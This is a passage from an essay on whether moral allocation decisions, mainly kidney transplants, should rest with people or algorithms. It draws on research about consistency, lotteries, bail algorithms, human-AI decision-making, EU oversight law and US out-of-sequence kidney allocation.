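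Where the decision itself remains indeterminate, the most workable versions of the "neither" and "both" views allow either option, so the choice could be left to a surgeon, a program or a coin toss. Williams points out that this would, awkwardly, let someone who had promised to bring something blue bring a greenish-blue fork even though a plainly blue spoon was available. Williams therefore prefers degrees of truth, which favour the option that is permissible to the highest degree. Someone would then have to estimate those degrees, and people may or may not be better at that than machines.

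Williams's own proposal, called mind making, is to make a judgment call and stick to it in similar cases. Any choice that isn't determinately wrong is permissible. A critic who condemned a surgeon for favouring A would have to take a side on the question that is indeterminate. The surgeon may still feel uneasy, because she now judges that choosing B would have been wrong and knows she could easily have chosen it.

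Mind making treats consistency as part of choosing well, but a program can also give a consideration the same weight in every case. Patients would get the same treatment whether a person or a program applied that weight, even if storing a number doesn't count as making up one's mind.

A resolution of this kind also binds only the person who makes it, so two surgeons at the same hospital could follow opposite resolutions for thirty years. To be consistent, the hospital has to make the resolution itself.

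### Like cases and predictable decisions

A hospital might give a kidney to patient A instead of patient B in January. In June, it might turn down a patient with the same prognosis, wait and family as A in favor of someone just like B. The June patient can't show that the hospital chose wrongly, because either choice was permissible. But he can complain that nothing about him explains why he did worse than A.

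The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness captures this kind of complaint. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that, on Broome's account, people have a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it, and claims are essentially comparative. A hospital therefore acts unfairly if it treats two equal claims differently for no reason, even if it could defend each decision separately.

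Treating like cases alike is a weaker requirement than it seems. No two patients are identical, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and a committee that disagrees about the value of waiting will disagree about which cases are alike. The principle also doesn't always require the same result. If the hospital had drawn lots in both January and June, with the same odds, the June patient would have lost the draw but had the same chance as A.

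Consistency also helps people plan. If A knows how the hospital counts waiting time, A can decide whether to register somewhere else or ask a relative to donate. Patients need to know the rule for this to work, even if the rule isn't correct, so a program that consistently applies a secret formula helps A plan no more than an inconsistent surgeon does.

A known rule is also easier to exploit. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss a model in which gaming works best when everyone faces a single evaluation. If one formula counts waiting from the day of registration, doctors everywhere have a reason to register patients early. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging several scores, so that gaming any one of them has less effect.

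### Choices that add up to a loss

Inconsistent choices can also leave someone worse off by any standard. Suppose a person has A and swaps it for B, where neither is determinately better. Someone then offers her a slightly worse version of A in exchange for B. Again neither is determinately better, and she swaps. Each trade was permissible, but she has ended up with a worse version of what she started with.

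The same thing could happen to the kidney. In the morning, a surgeon who gives 3 points for each year of waiting assigns it to A. At midday, a colleague who gives 1 point reassigns it to B. In the evening, the first surgeon returns and reassigns it to A, who would now gain only 9.5 years because of the delay.

| | Score at 1 point per year | Score at 3 points per year |
|---|---|---|
| A in the morning | 20 | 30 |
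| B | 23 | 29 |
| A in the evening | 19.5 | 29.5 |

Each switch makes sense given the weight its surgeon used, but the final result is half a point worse than leaving the kidney with A, whichever weight one uses.

One reply is that the woman could refuse the second trade because she remembers having had the better version of A, without thinking that A is better than B. A related reply is that deciders can judge whole plans instead of single steps. Williams notes that standard decision rules determinately forbid the sequence of trades when applied to it as a whole. The trading argument therefore shows that people should keep track of their choices, but not that they must settle every similar choice in the same way.

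These replies are weaker when a hospital's surgeons treat different patients. Suppose that in one case, favouring the patient who has waited a year longer would mean losing 2.5 years of life. The surgeon who values a year of waiting at 3 years of life favours that patient. In a second case, favouring the patient who has waited a year longer would mean losing only 1.5 years, but the colleague who values a year of waiting at 1 year of life refuses. Between them, they have given up 2.5 years of life to favour one patient who had waited a year longer. If each had decided the other way, they would still have favoured one such patient but given up only 1.5 years.

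The hospital has lost a year of life and gained nothing, no matter how much waiting should count. Applying either surgeon's weight to both cases would have avoided the mistake. Neither surgeon contradicted herself, so remembering their own past decisions wouldn't have helped unless they also shared their records and coordinated.

A public body that allocates thousands of organs can't easily dismiss this loss by arguing that years lived by different people don't add up to anything that matters. The example therefore gives a reason for consistency even when nobody can say which weight is correct, though surgeons who followed a common rule would achieve that consistency just as well as a program.

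### One model used everywhere

A common rule has the disadvantage of applying one arbitrary decision to everyone. If every hospital values waiting at 1 point, patients like A are never chosen.

Hiring offers some evidence of what happens when many organisations rely on similar models. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and models recommended some of them based on how they played. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none.

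Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often ten different applicants, one for each position, would all have been rejected. A single applicant was rejected for all ten more often than that. The researchers then looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that rejections there matched the pattern expected if the firms decided independently.

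The comparison is suggestive, but it probably overstates the effect of sharing a supplier. The earlier study used applications designed to be about equally appealing, so firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent human recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The two studies also covered different kinds of jobs and used different definitions of success.

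Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This is even clearer with kidneys, because a hundred kidneys go to a hundred patients under any rule, and a shared rule can change only who misses out.

Variety doesn't always spread the misfortune more evenly, either. In one of their examples, every firm ranks the same candidate second, so that candidate never gets a job. Similarly, if two hospitals each have one kidney, and one considers only years of life while the other considers only waiting time, a patient could rank second at both and get neither kidney.

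| | Years gained | Years waited | Score at 2 points per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second patient | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Third patient | 20 | 7 | 34 |

The first hospital chooses the first patient and the second hospital chooses the second. The third patient does well on both criteria but gets nothing, although a shared rule that combined the criteria would have put him first. Varied deciders help people with extreme profiles if the deciders have extreme views.

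Variety may also make decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each of them used before. Independent judgments together contain more information than a single shared one. This matters for predicting survival and for moral questions whose answer nobody knows. Where there is no answer, varied opinions may still help the public see how different weights work out in practice.

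A shared model can be consistently wrong too, though an auditor may find the error more easily. American regulators look for groups whose selection rate is significantly lower than the most successful group's and less than four-fifths of it. In the pymetrics data, no racial group met both conditions across all positions combined. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, Black applicants met both in about 11 percent of them. The researchers could also rerun the models to see how a sample of applicants would have fared elsewhere, which nobody can do with 156 human recruiters.

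### Lotteries, and whether human noise is one

If the worry is that patients like A never win, the hospital could hold a lottery. Broome's argument for lotteries is most persuasive when claims are equal. If two patients have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way, giving the kidney to one without a draw overrides the other's claim. A draw gives both a chance, which Broome regards as a substitute for getting the kidney.

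A and B don't clearly have equal claims, since an extra month for A wouldn't settle the choice between them. Broome extends his view to unequal claims by proposing lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim, and Jain and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which each person's chance is their share of the total claim strength. Using the scores above as a rough measure, A's chance would be 20 in 43, or 47 percent, if waiting is worth 1 point a year, and 30 in 59, or 51 percent, if it is worth 3. Under a fixed rule, the same change in the weight would take A from being sure to lose to being sure to win. The hospital's arbitrary choice of weight matters much less in the lottery, although the odds also depend on where the points scale starts.

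Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical of weighted lotteries. They point out that Broome offers little argument for them beyond finding them plausible, and suggest that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if the ideal chances were 90 and 10 percent, always choosing the first person would be closer to the ideal than a coin toss. That is right, but it doesn't help with A and B. If their ideal chances are near 50 percent, always choosing the same person is about as far from the ideal as possible. And if it is indeterminate whose claim is stronger, giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim doesn't settle who should get it.

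With a lottery, a patient who would gain a month would occasionally be chosen over one who would gain forty years, and drawing lots separately in each case would waste years again, as in the example of the two surgeons. Lotteries therefore seem sensible only for close cases.

Defenders of human deciders might say that people already provide a lottery because they disagree and waver, and this is partly true. In Boerstler and colleagues' survey, participants hardly ever wavered over easy pairs of patients but did so much more over contested ones, which is where a lottery should operate. If a hospital picked its surgeon at random from people like those participants, patient A would have roughly a 53 percent chance of being chosen.

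But a fair lottery depends only on people's claims, and human variation may depend on other things. A sympathetic defendant swayed the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o. Such variation favours people who are good at attracting sympathy. Variation from tiredness might be less harmful if patients' cases came up in random order, but not if the hospital always discussed one clinic's patients last. A hospital could test its surgeons by giving them the same close cases with only the time of day or the patient's name changed. If that changed their decisions, the surgeons would not be running a fair lottery.

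Some patients may also get more chances than others. Hedden and Raghavan observe that when firms use different algorithms, people who submit more applications tend to get better matches, and these people are often richer. A patient who can afford to register with five hospitals has five chances of finding a surgeon who values waiting.

Finally, a surgeon who chooses patient B over patient A usually tells A that B had the better claim. A never learns that another surgeon, or the same surgeon on another day, might have chosen A. A hospital that wants to choose by lottery should do so openly, and a computer can run the lottery.

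### Judges who should not say why they decided

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox approaches the question through normative uncertainty instead of indeterminacy, and argues that this uncertainty weakens a leading argument on each side of the debate about human decisions.

The argument for human deciders is that people are owed an explanation. Cox takes this to mean an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are the ones that produced it. Machine-learning systems may be unable to give one, because their workings are too complicated to follow or have no intuitive connection with the result. Cox argues that conscientious human judges often can't give one either.

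Her example is an imaginary lawsuit. A driverless car is heading for a crowded intersection, where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks the car and makes it swerve, which saves the students but injures a cyclist called Primo. Primo sues, and the judge, Hugh Mann, is torn equally between two legal theories. Under the first, Primo should win because Turner used him as a mere means of saving others. Under the second, Turner has a complete defence because she acted out of public necessity. Under each theory, the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

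Since the judge has no more reason to favour one side than the other, Cox thinks it is rational for him to toss a coin. Suppose Turner wins the toss. If the judge writes that he found the case hard and tossed a coin, his ruling is wrong according to both theories, since both regard the case as clear. He does better to write that public necessity is a complete defence, which is a respectable justification but not the reason Turner won. Cox thinks the same problem arises when cases are less evenly balanced and the methods for deciding them are more sophisticated than a coin toss.

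This argument succeeds against anyone who claims that good judges always reveal their real reasons but, as Cox recognises, it doesn't show that machines have any advantage. A litigant might also mind a hidden coin toss less than hidden prejudice, though an outsider would find it difficult to tell them apart.

It also depends on the case being one of uncertainty rather than indeterminacy. If it is truly indeterminate whether A or B should get the kidney, a committee can say, "Neither had the better claim, so we drew lots." That statement would be accurate, and it would both justify the decision and explain how it was made. A human decider, or a simple program, can therefore report indeterminacy more openly than Judge Mann can report his doubts.

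### Why following the likeliest view can go wrong

Cox also criticizes the better-decision argument. She says its supporters assume that we know what "better" means, and also tend to assume that designers can "just pick" the most plausible view and build it in. She thinks this is irrational for two reasons.

The first concerns dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as good on every view and better on some. Suppose a committee's favourite theory ranks A and B equally, and a less likely theory favours A. Choosing A can't be a mistake on either theory. But a program that contains only the favourite theory would rank them equally and might choose B.

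The second is about stakes. Suppose a committee must choose between policies X and Y, and has 60 percent confidence in one moral view and 40 percent in another.

| | Score on the likelier view (60%) | Score on the other view (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 100 | 45.4 |

If the committee follows the more likely view, it chooses X. The expected score of X is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the expected score of Y is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 100 = 45.4. By choosing X, the committee avoids a tiny mistake but accepts a 40 percent risk of an enormous one. Cox's example is a robot judge that follows a theory that has a 90 percent probability of being correct, and so risks a huge injustice to avoid a minor one. Both objections also appear in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord.

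Any calculation of expected moral value, including this one, needs a single scale for the rival views. If one divides all the second view's scores by 100, it still ranks Y above X in the same proportions, but Y's expected score falls to 5.4 + 0.4 = 5.8, so X has the higher expected score. Neither theory determines which scale is right, and some theories rank options without scoring them. Cox accepts that nobody has solved this problem, and cites MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord as noting that leading philosophers thought it might be insoluble. So the example is a good reason not to ignore the less likely view, but it doesn't provide a formula to replace the favourite theory.

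Williams would reject this use of the calculation for a different reason. Williams holds that uncertainty about facts affects what someone ought to do, but uncertainty about morality doesn't. If the second moral view is correct, the committee ought to choose Y, however unlikely it thought that view was. Williams separates this from the question of what is rational for someone who wants to act morally but is unsure what morality requires. Cox is asking that question, and a committee faces it when it has to write a program.

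Cox's objection also applies to people, since a surgeon who always follows her favourite theory makes the same mistakes as the robot. Cox suggests that wise judges take their doubts into account, particularly when a case reveals a feature that makes them reconsider their theory, but she offers no evidence of how often real judges do this.

### How much to decide in advance

Cox concludes that the debate should focus less on humans and machines than on the "scope of choice", or how much to decide at once. For example, a diner can order each dish separately, choose a set menu or commit to a diet. Writing a conventional program is like committing to a diet, because the designers decide thousands of cases in advance.

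That is reasonable for driving. Human drivers also rely on rules set in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels, since they have no time to think. Courts are different, because part of their purpose is to confront hard cases, and a new case can expose a doubt nobody had noticed. Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope and admits that the choice can change the outcome.

Kidney allocation falls in between. Similar choices recur constantly, and deciding them one at a time can waste years of life, which favours a general rule. But a patient may have a feature that the committee never considered and that one plausible moral view treats as extremely important. This is a reason to let someone flag the case and, if necessary, reopen the rule, but a weaker reason to let each surgeon use different weights for ordinary patients.

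Cox's objection is also narrower than her title suggests, since she welcomes machines that are uncertain about their objective. In what computer scientists call an assistance game, a machine tries to achieve a person's goal without being given that goal at the start, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. She also thinks language models could help judges by pointing out conflicts between the judges' principles.

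Today's language models probably aren't hardwired in her sense. Their developers choose training objectives in advance but don't usually build in one complete moral theory, and a model can describe several theories and estimate what is at stake under each. A model whose verdict changes when someone moves its instructions into a different message isn't applying one fixed theory either.

Some models have nevertheless behaved as if they had just picked one view. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* reports that the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and tended to disregard the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, though some prompts made the models a little less rigid. The models did not always favor the same view, but they gave little weight to whichever one the instructions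 left out, which is the error Cox describes. Newer models may be better at balancing the two.

A hospital could ask a newer model to assess A and B under several moral views and refer the case to a committee whenever a mistake would be very serious under any of them. Someone would still have to choose the list of views and the threshold for "very serious", and the hospital would then have hardwired both.

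## Whether a human with the last word improves the decision

Referring a case to a committee helps only if the committee decides better than the program would have. Researchers have mostly tested this on decisions they can later score as right or wrong, and some of the best evidence comes from American bail hearings.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. It appears to be the Yang study that Sunstein cited. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release, and released 54 percent of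 those recommended for detention.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how often such defendants commit misconduct when released. The researchers used those cases to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's own release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being lenient. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of those 83 with the estimated misconduct of the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

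On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random when to overrule the algorithm.

The better judges resembled the rest in age, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent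 crime.

It would be hard to let only the good judges overrule the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them individually, and a court can't pick them out by how often they disagree with the algorithm. The study also tested a limited kind of human judgment, since judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might do better, although research on clinical judgment gives little reason to expect interviews to help much.

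*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw a risk tool's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Seeing it didn't make their decisions more accurate, and the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, requiring cash bail from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

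The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A tool can rank defendants well and still be too strict or too lenient. How strict it should be depends on how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily, which is a moral question that a county can settle once, for all defendants.

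Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. The economist Alex Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a defendant reoffended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. The judges returned to their usual behavior after the election. Dyevre (2026) reports in *Man and Machine* that, across the literature, such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

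### When people and AI decide together

Bail is only one field, and its algorithms are simple. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

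The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. For decisions between fixed options, that loss was 0.27. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

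| Task | AI alone | People alone | People advised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This seems plausible, and it is a problem for human oversight of strong systems. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person with the last word did better with the AI's advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

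Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The second result rests on only 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. Even with newer AI, though, combinations still seem to do worse than the better of the two working alone.

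Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was a correlation, but it fits the finding that doctors are often better at gathering information than at combining it. Another possibility is to pool human and AI answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone, because they made different mistakes. Pooling doesn't require a human to have the last word, and a senior doctor who could discard the pooled answer might lose some of the benefit.

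Some simple arithmetic shows when a veto is worth having. Let *e* be the share of a program's recommendations that are clearly wrong, *c* the share of those that a surgeon corrects, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that she wrongly overturns. If all mistakes are equally bad, her veto reduces them when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60 percent of a program's bad recommendations and overturns 5 percent of its good ones. If the program makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, she corrects 6 and adds 4.5, which leaves 8.5 mistakes. If a better program makes only 4 mistakes, then at the same rates she corrects 2.4 and adds 4.8, which raises the total to 6.4. Her veto reduces mistakes only when the program is wrong in more than about 8 percent of cases.

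A hospital can use this calculation for kidneys that a patient's body would reject, but not for the choice between A and B, where there may be no mistake to correct.

### When a model gives its moral opinion first

A surgeon who reads a program's answer before choosing between A and B makes the final decision, but the answer may have strongly influenced it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested how strong this influence can be with 165 people in Russia. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everybody else in the room had done so.

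Participants answered 18 dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answers. The remaining two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI. One heard only answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors' and recordings' answers went against the control group's usual ones.

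On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group with actors averaged 1.12, the group that heard an AI give reasons averaged 1.23, and the group that heard an AI give only answers averaged 1.56. Adding a sentence or two of reasons clearly made the AI more persuasive. The gap between the first two groups could easily be chance, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't prove that an AI that gives reasons is as influential as a crowd.

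Participants spoke their answers aloud and wrote them on a private form. The spoken answer differed from the written one in 56 percent of cases with the actors, but in only 2.6 percent with the reasoning AI. People seem to have gone along with the actors to avoid embarrassment, whereas those who followed the AI mostly meant it. One of them said afterwards, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The paper cites an earlier finding by Krügel and colleagues that people follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimate how much it has influenced them.

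This isn't clearly a failure, because people ought to be moved by good arguments and nobody can show that the control group's answers were correct. But the researchers had chosen the recorded answers because most people would disagree with them. A hospital couldn't rely on surgeons to resist a program with a subtle bias if its explanations were convincing, and asking the surgeons whether they felt free to disagree wouldn't reveal the problem.

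Experts can also correct a machine's mistakes too little. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with the same deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the 1,300 teachers left 22 percent more unfairness uncorrected if it was labelled as AI's.

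A hospital could ask surgeons to write down their own choice, with reasons, before seeing the program's. Disagreements and changes of mind would then be informative, and the hospital would at least know whose judgment it was getting. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and busy surgeons might come to treat the first answer as a formality.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the right that Huq criticises, allows organisations to make significant decisions by solely automated means only when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article therefore often gives people the right to have a human review an automated decision, rather than to have a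 human make it in the first place.

Token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. European regulators' guidance requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a program whose ranking a hospital nearly always followed.

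Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be designed so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to make each decision.

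Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can do harm. A government can defend a poor system by pointing to the person who checks it, and when the system harms someone, the checker is blamed instead of those who bought or designed it. Green would require agencies to provide evidence in advance that an algorithm suits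 the task and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

The bail and grading studies support his premise fairly well. His point about blame also weakens the argument that a human decider gives people someone to hold responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited program advises it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert can't see how it works and has good reason to think it isn't biased. He made the final decision, yet it seems unfair to blame him for the discrimination.

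Philosophers developed the idea of meaningful human control partly to prevent this. Kozlovski discusses Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's version, which requires the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons. It also requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Naming a safety driver as responsible for a self-driving car isn't enough if she lacks the right training or can't realistically intervene in time.

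For a surgeon who checks a kidney program's rankings, meaningful control requires time to read the file, information about how the program reached its ranking, authority to reject the ranking without being punished, and the competence to spot a mistake. Most hospitals could measure at least the time surgeons spend. Surgeons who approve each ranking in ten seconds don't have meaningful control, even if hospital policy gives them the final decision.

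Kozlovski's own concern is that the theory has largely ignored cases where reasons don't favour a single option. If the reasons favour neither A nor B, it is unclear what a system would have to do to respond to them properly. The surgeon can have complete control of the choice and still have no better basis for it than the program had. Her control would let her notice such a case only if the program's designers had made it display close calls.

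### American kidneys that leave the list

American kidney allocation shows what happens when people can depart from a public rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the policy. Its committees publish proposals for comment, and The Alliance, an organ donation group, says the board considers the comments before it votes. Software then ranks the eligible patients for each kidney, mainly by waiting time but also by factors such as distance, whether the patient is a child, and whether the patient's immune system makes a match hard to find.

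A regional procurement organisation offers the kidney to transplant centres in the order of the list, and each centre can decline on its patient's behalf without having to tell the patient. According to *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System*, more than 80 percent of donated kidneys go to someone who wasn't first in line, because centres turned down earlier offers.

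The procurement organisation can also abandon the order of the list and offer the kidney to a centre it expects to accept. That centre may then give it to any of its patients. In one case that the New York Times investigated (reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

Such departures used to be rare. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) uses national registry data and reports that 328 kidneys were transplanted out of sequence in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. The *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, a template for monitoring these departures from HRSA, a federal health agency, gives a median rate across procurement organisations of 18.5 percent of kidney allocations in the year to November 2025. The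 two figures measure slightly different things, so the lower one doesn't establish that the practice has declined.

Organisations record a reason for each patient they skip, but the reasons explain little. Yu and colleagues identified roughly 15 million skipped offers, and about 91 percent were coded as an "expedited placement attempt", which is close to a description of skipping the list. Donor medical urgency accounted for about 0.02 percent. Some out-of-sequence allocations have no recognisable code, and *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* concludes that this leads people to underestimate how often they happen.

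Organisations defend skipping as a way to save kidneys that would otherwise be wasted. This is a serious argument, since a kidney deteriorates while centres consider it. To examine this argument, Yu and colleagues studied 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated by following the list and the other by departing from it.

| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that left the list |
|---|---|---|
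| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Recipient's median time on dialysis | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |

(The dialysis times leave out people who received a kidney before they needed dialysis.)

Because each pair came from one donor, poor donor quality can't explain much of the difference. In 2024 organisations also typically started skipping patients at place 28 on the list, after about ten centres had received an offer, compared with place 393 in 2020. Transplant specialists don't usually call a kidney hard to place until it has passed place 100. Patients and kidneys in the two groups survived about equally well, so the recipients further down the list didn't do noticeably better.

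The study included only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many would have gone to waste without the shortcut. Kidneys allocated out of list order had been without a blood supply for longer, 24 hours compared with 19, which may be partly a cause of the skipping and partly a result. Some of these departures from the list were probably sensible, but they often disadvantaged the people who had waited longest, like patient A. The organisations looked for a centre that would accept quickly, and the centre picked the patient. In effect, the organisations gave waiting time less weight than the public process had set, without a vote, though they may not have intended to.

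The government has responded mainly by making departures from the allocation sequence visible. The health secretary issued a directive in February 2025, and the OPTN answered with a plan to clarify policies and improve compliance. In June the OPTN settled on a definition of out-of-sequence allocation, according to the annual report of SRTR, the national transplant registry. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes a public dashboard that the health department launched in August. Each organisation now also gets a monthly compliance report.

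Changing the rules has been slower. In January 2026, the leaders of the network's working group told the OPTN board that their proposals were still conceptual. By April, according to a summary of another board meeting, policy solutions were advancing, but implementing them would require coordination with new technology and limited resources. The GAO, which audits the federal government, found that the health department had no detailed plan for fixing the weaknesses it had identified in organ allocation.

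### Which job to give people

The evidence is weakest for having a person decide every case while seeing the machine's answer. When the machine is better than the person, the person usually makes the result worse in cases researchers can score. Researchers can't score a choice like the one between A and B, and the conformity experiment casts doubt on how independent the person's view would be there. A hospital that wants surgeons to make these choices needs some other reason, such as what patients are owed.

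A narrow veto has more support. A surgeon may know that a patient has developed an infection since the hospital last updated the file, much as the best bail judges knew things that the algorithm didn't. Her reason for a veto should be specific enough for someone else to check, unlike "expedited placement attempt". In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview about research on loan decisions, a researcher similarly says that performance improves when lenders set rules for when and how staff may override an algorithm.

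The power to block a result should also be separate from the power to choose its replacement. If a centre declines a kidney because the patient has an infection, the kidney can go to the next person on the list, and the centre gains nothing by declining. An organisation that skips the list, however, chooses who gets the kidney. Even ordinary refusals can give a centre that choice. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys* points out that when one centre treats all the patients at the top of the list, it can refuse a kidney for one and accept it for another lower down.

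None of these studies directly tests whether people write better rules than machines do, but they show how much the rules matter. In Wisconsin, the tool's main fault was that it was too strict, which the county could have changed for everyone. American kidney policy gave weight to waiting time, but thousands of separate departures from the policy then reduced that weight. Both a pattern of overrides and a surgeon's reported doubts can still give a committee reason to reconsider a weight.

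## Whether people's dislike of machine moral decisions is a reason

If a hospital lets a program rank its kidney patients, the patients may object, however well the program works. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human judge to an algorithm that does as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term in a study of how people choose between human and statistical forecasters. People were especially averse to the algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

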